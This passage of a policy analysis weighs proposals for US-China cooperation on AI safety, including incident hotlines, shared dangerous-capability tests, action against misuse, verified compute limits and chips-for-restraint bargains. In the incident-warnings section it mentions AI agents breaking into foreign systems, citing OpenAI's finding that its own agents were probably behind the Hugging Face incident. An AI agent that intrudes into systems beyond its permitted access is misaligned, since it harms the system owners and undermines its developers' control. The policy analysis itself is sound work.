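Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks for a country that works on AI safety with a rival. The work might make AI in general more powerful, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They judge common protocols and verification research easier to share than infrastructure and model evaluation methods.

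The proposals now under discussion differ a good deal in how much they would expose:

| Proposal | What each side would reveal | Closest precedent | What went wrong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | its companies' failures | outbreak reporting | officials hid outbreaks to avoid blame |
| Shared test methods | how it finds a model's dangerous abilities | nuclear laboratory exchanges | accusations of spying ended them |
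| Action against non-state misuse | attackers' methods and how it detects them | counterterrorism after 2001 | the two sides disagreed about who was a terrorist |
| Verified limits | where its chips are and how it uses them | Open Skies flights | the United States left the treaty |
| Chips for restraint | whatever is needed to prove restraint | tariff relief for fentanyl controls | China's help depended on new offers |

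### Incident warnings

The US and China could report AI incidents to each other while revealing fairly little about their models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the two sides first agree on what counts as an AI incident and what information to report, which doesn't require describing a model's inner workings. Daniel Castro of ITIF, an American technology think tank, says countries can report incidents to each other without having the same laws.

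As with epidemics, the first country to report a problem may also take the blame. A company whose agent has broken into a foreign system has much the same reason to keep quiet as a Chinese official had during SARS. The company may also not know what happened. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident indicates that the company took about a week to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. If a channel opened only once a company was certain, it could be too late to prevent a misunderstanding.

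Beijing has been suspicious of hotlines before. According to ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read*, Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under Obama, recalled that her Chinese counterparts wanted concessions, such as American silence on Taiwan or human rights, in return for measures to reduce military risk. They also said such measures would encourage the United States to behave more dangerously. Flournoy said China had never been willing to discuss them, which seems too strong, because the two militaries had direct lines by 2022.

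This time, China may have got something in return for agreeing to the AI channel, which was part of the same package as tariff cuts and a longer trade truce, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* If Beijing sees the channel as part of that bargain, it might stop using the channel when the truce ends.

The H7N9 outbreak suggests that warnings are easier between scientists who already know each other. Chinese and American flu scientists did when the virus appeared, and it caused no epidemic abroad. Regular exchanges about minor AI incidents could give technical staff similar experience with each other before a serious incident. VOA reports that some experts would consider even a first exchange of information about recent incidents a success.

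### Shared test methods

MacCarthy and Schonander favour exchanging test methods and suggest starting with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure.

Bucknall and colleagues' analysis suggests that only the reliability work would be easy to share. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers try to draw out its best performance, and the same techniques can make the model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved its results on many tasks. A precise test for a dangerous ability also lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress towards it. Governments may therefore be least willing to share the tests that matter most for security.

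The two countries have also tested for different things. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked institute checked whether models would produce information about hazardous chemicals, which it classed as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. The measure in American documents was how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A model could refuse every forbidden question in the Chinese test and still help a skilled chemist who asked about each step separately. Explaining this difference to each other would reveal much less than sharing the tests.

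AI talks also need the right participants. At the 2024 Geneva talks, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The nuclear laboratory exchanges did better because specialists from both countries worked together. But those exchanges collapsed over accusations of spying, and AI talks could too, especially if a Chinese company released a model resembling an American one soon afterwards.

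Outside government, American and Chinese researchers have plenty of experience working together. Bucknall and colleagues report that the two countries' scientists collaborate more than those of any other pair. China has been the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

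Chan proposes that the two governments share examples of attempted misuse, including the attackers' prompts, the model's responses and the attackers' apparent goals. He also wants common safety guidelines for advanced models, so that attackers refused by one country's models cannot simply use the other's. Bessent's concerns about non-state actors include the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

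The experience after 2001 suggests that the two countries should describe forbidden acts, such as using a model to design a pathogen, instead of naming forbidden groups. Chan's list of information to share includes "categories of threat actors". If China put exiled Uyghur organisations in such a category, Washington would have to reject the label or appear to endorse it, as it partly did with ETIM. The two sides could also disagree about whether a group of hackers worked for a government.

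Open-source models would soon test how far this cooperation could go. Restricting them might keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists, but it would also hurt Chinese companies that rely on them to win customers. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see American pressure for restrictions as an attempt to hold China back. They instead suggest joint research on making these models safer, which would avoid most of the harm to Chinese companies' competitive position.

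### Verified limits

Limits on AI development would require the most disclosure and have the least support. Chris McGuire wants talks to aim for agreements that would limit Chinese AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for the current talks. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

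Work on verification could begin without an agreement on limits. Bucknall and colleagues propose checks that would confirm a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, without showing how the model works. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed planes over one another's territory with approved cameras of limited resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its chips or security, and a country could hide a flaw in jointly written checking software that would let it cheat later. Publishing the software and paying people to find flaws would reduce the risk of such cheating.

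As with the Iran nuclear deal, however, inspections did not keep the United States in Open Skies, which it left in 2020.

### Chips in return for restraint

China has often wanted to link AI talks to American technology controls. Before Biden and Xi met in 2023, the newsletter writer Bill Bishop reported that Beijing wanted to use a proposed AI working group to complain about these controls, according to Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023). Chan thinks Xi may also want an understanding on how far American restrictions will go. This would limit what Washington could do, even if it gave China no more chips.

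MacCarthy and Schonander reject any deal that gives China more powerful chips in exchange for limits on Chinese models. One problem with such a deal is that Washington would have to keep finding something to offer, as it did in the fentanyl bargains. Chips would also be a riskier reward than lower tariffs, because Washington can raise a tariff again if China stops cooperating but cannot easily recover chips that Chinese companies have already installed.
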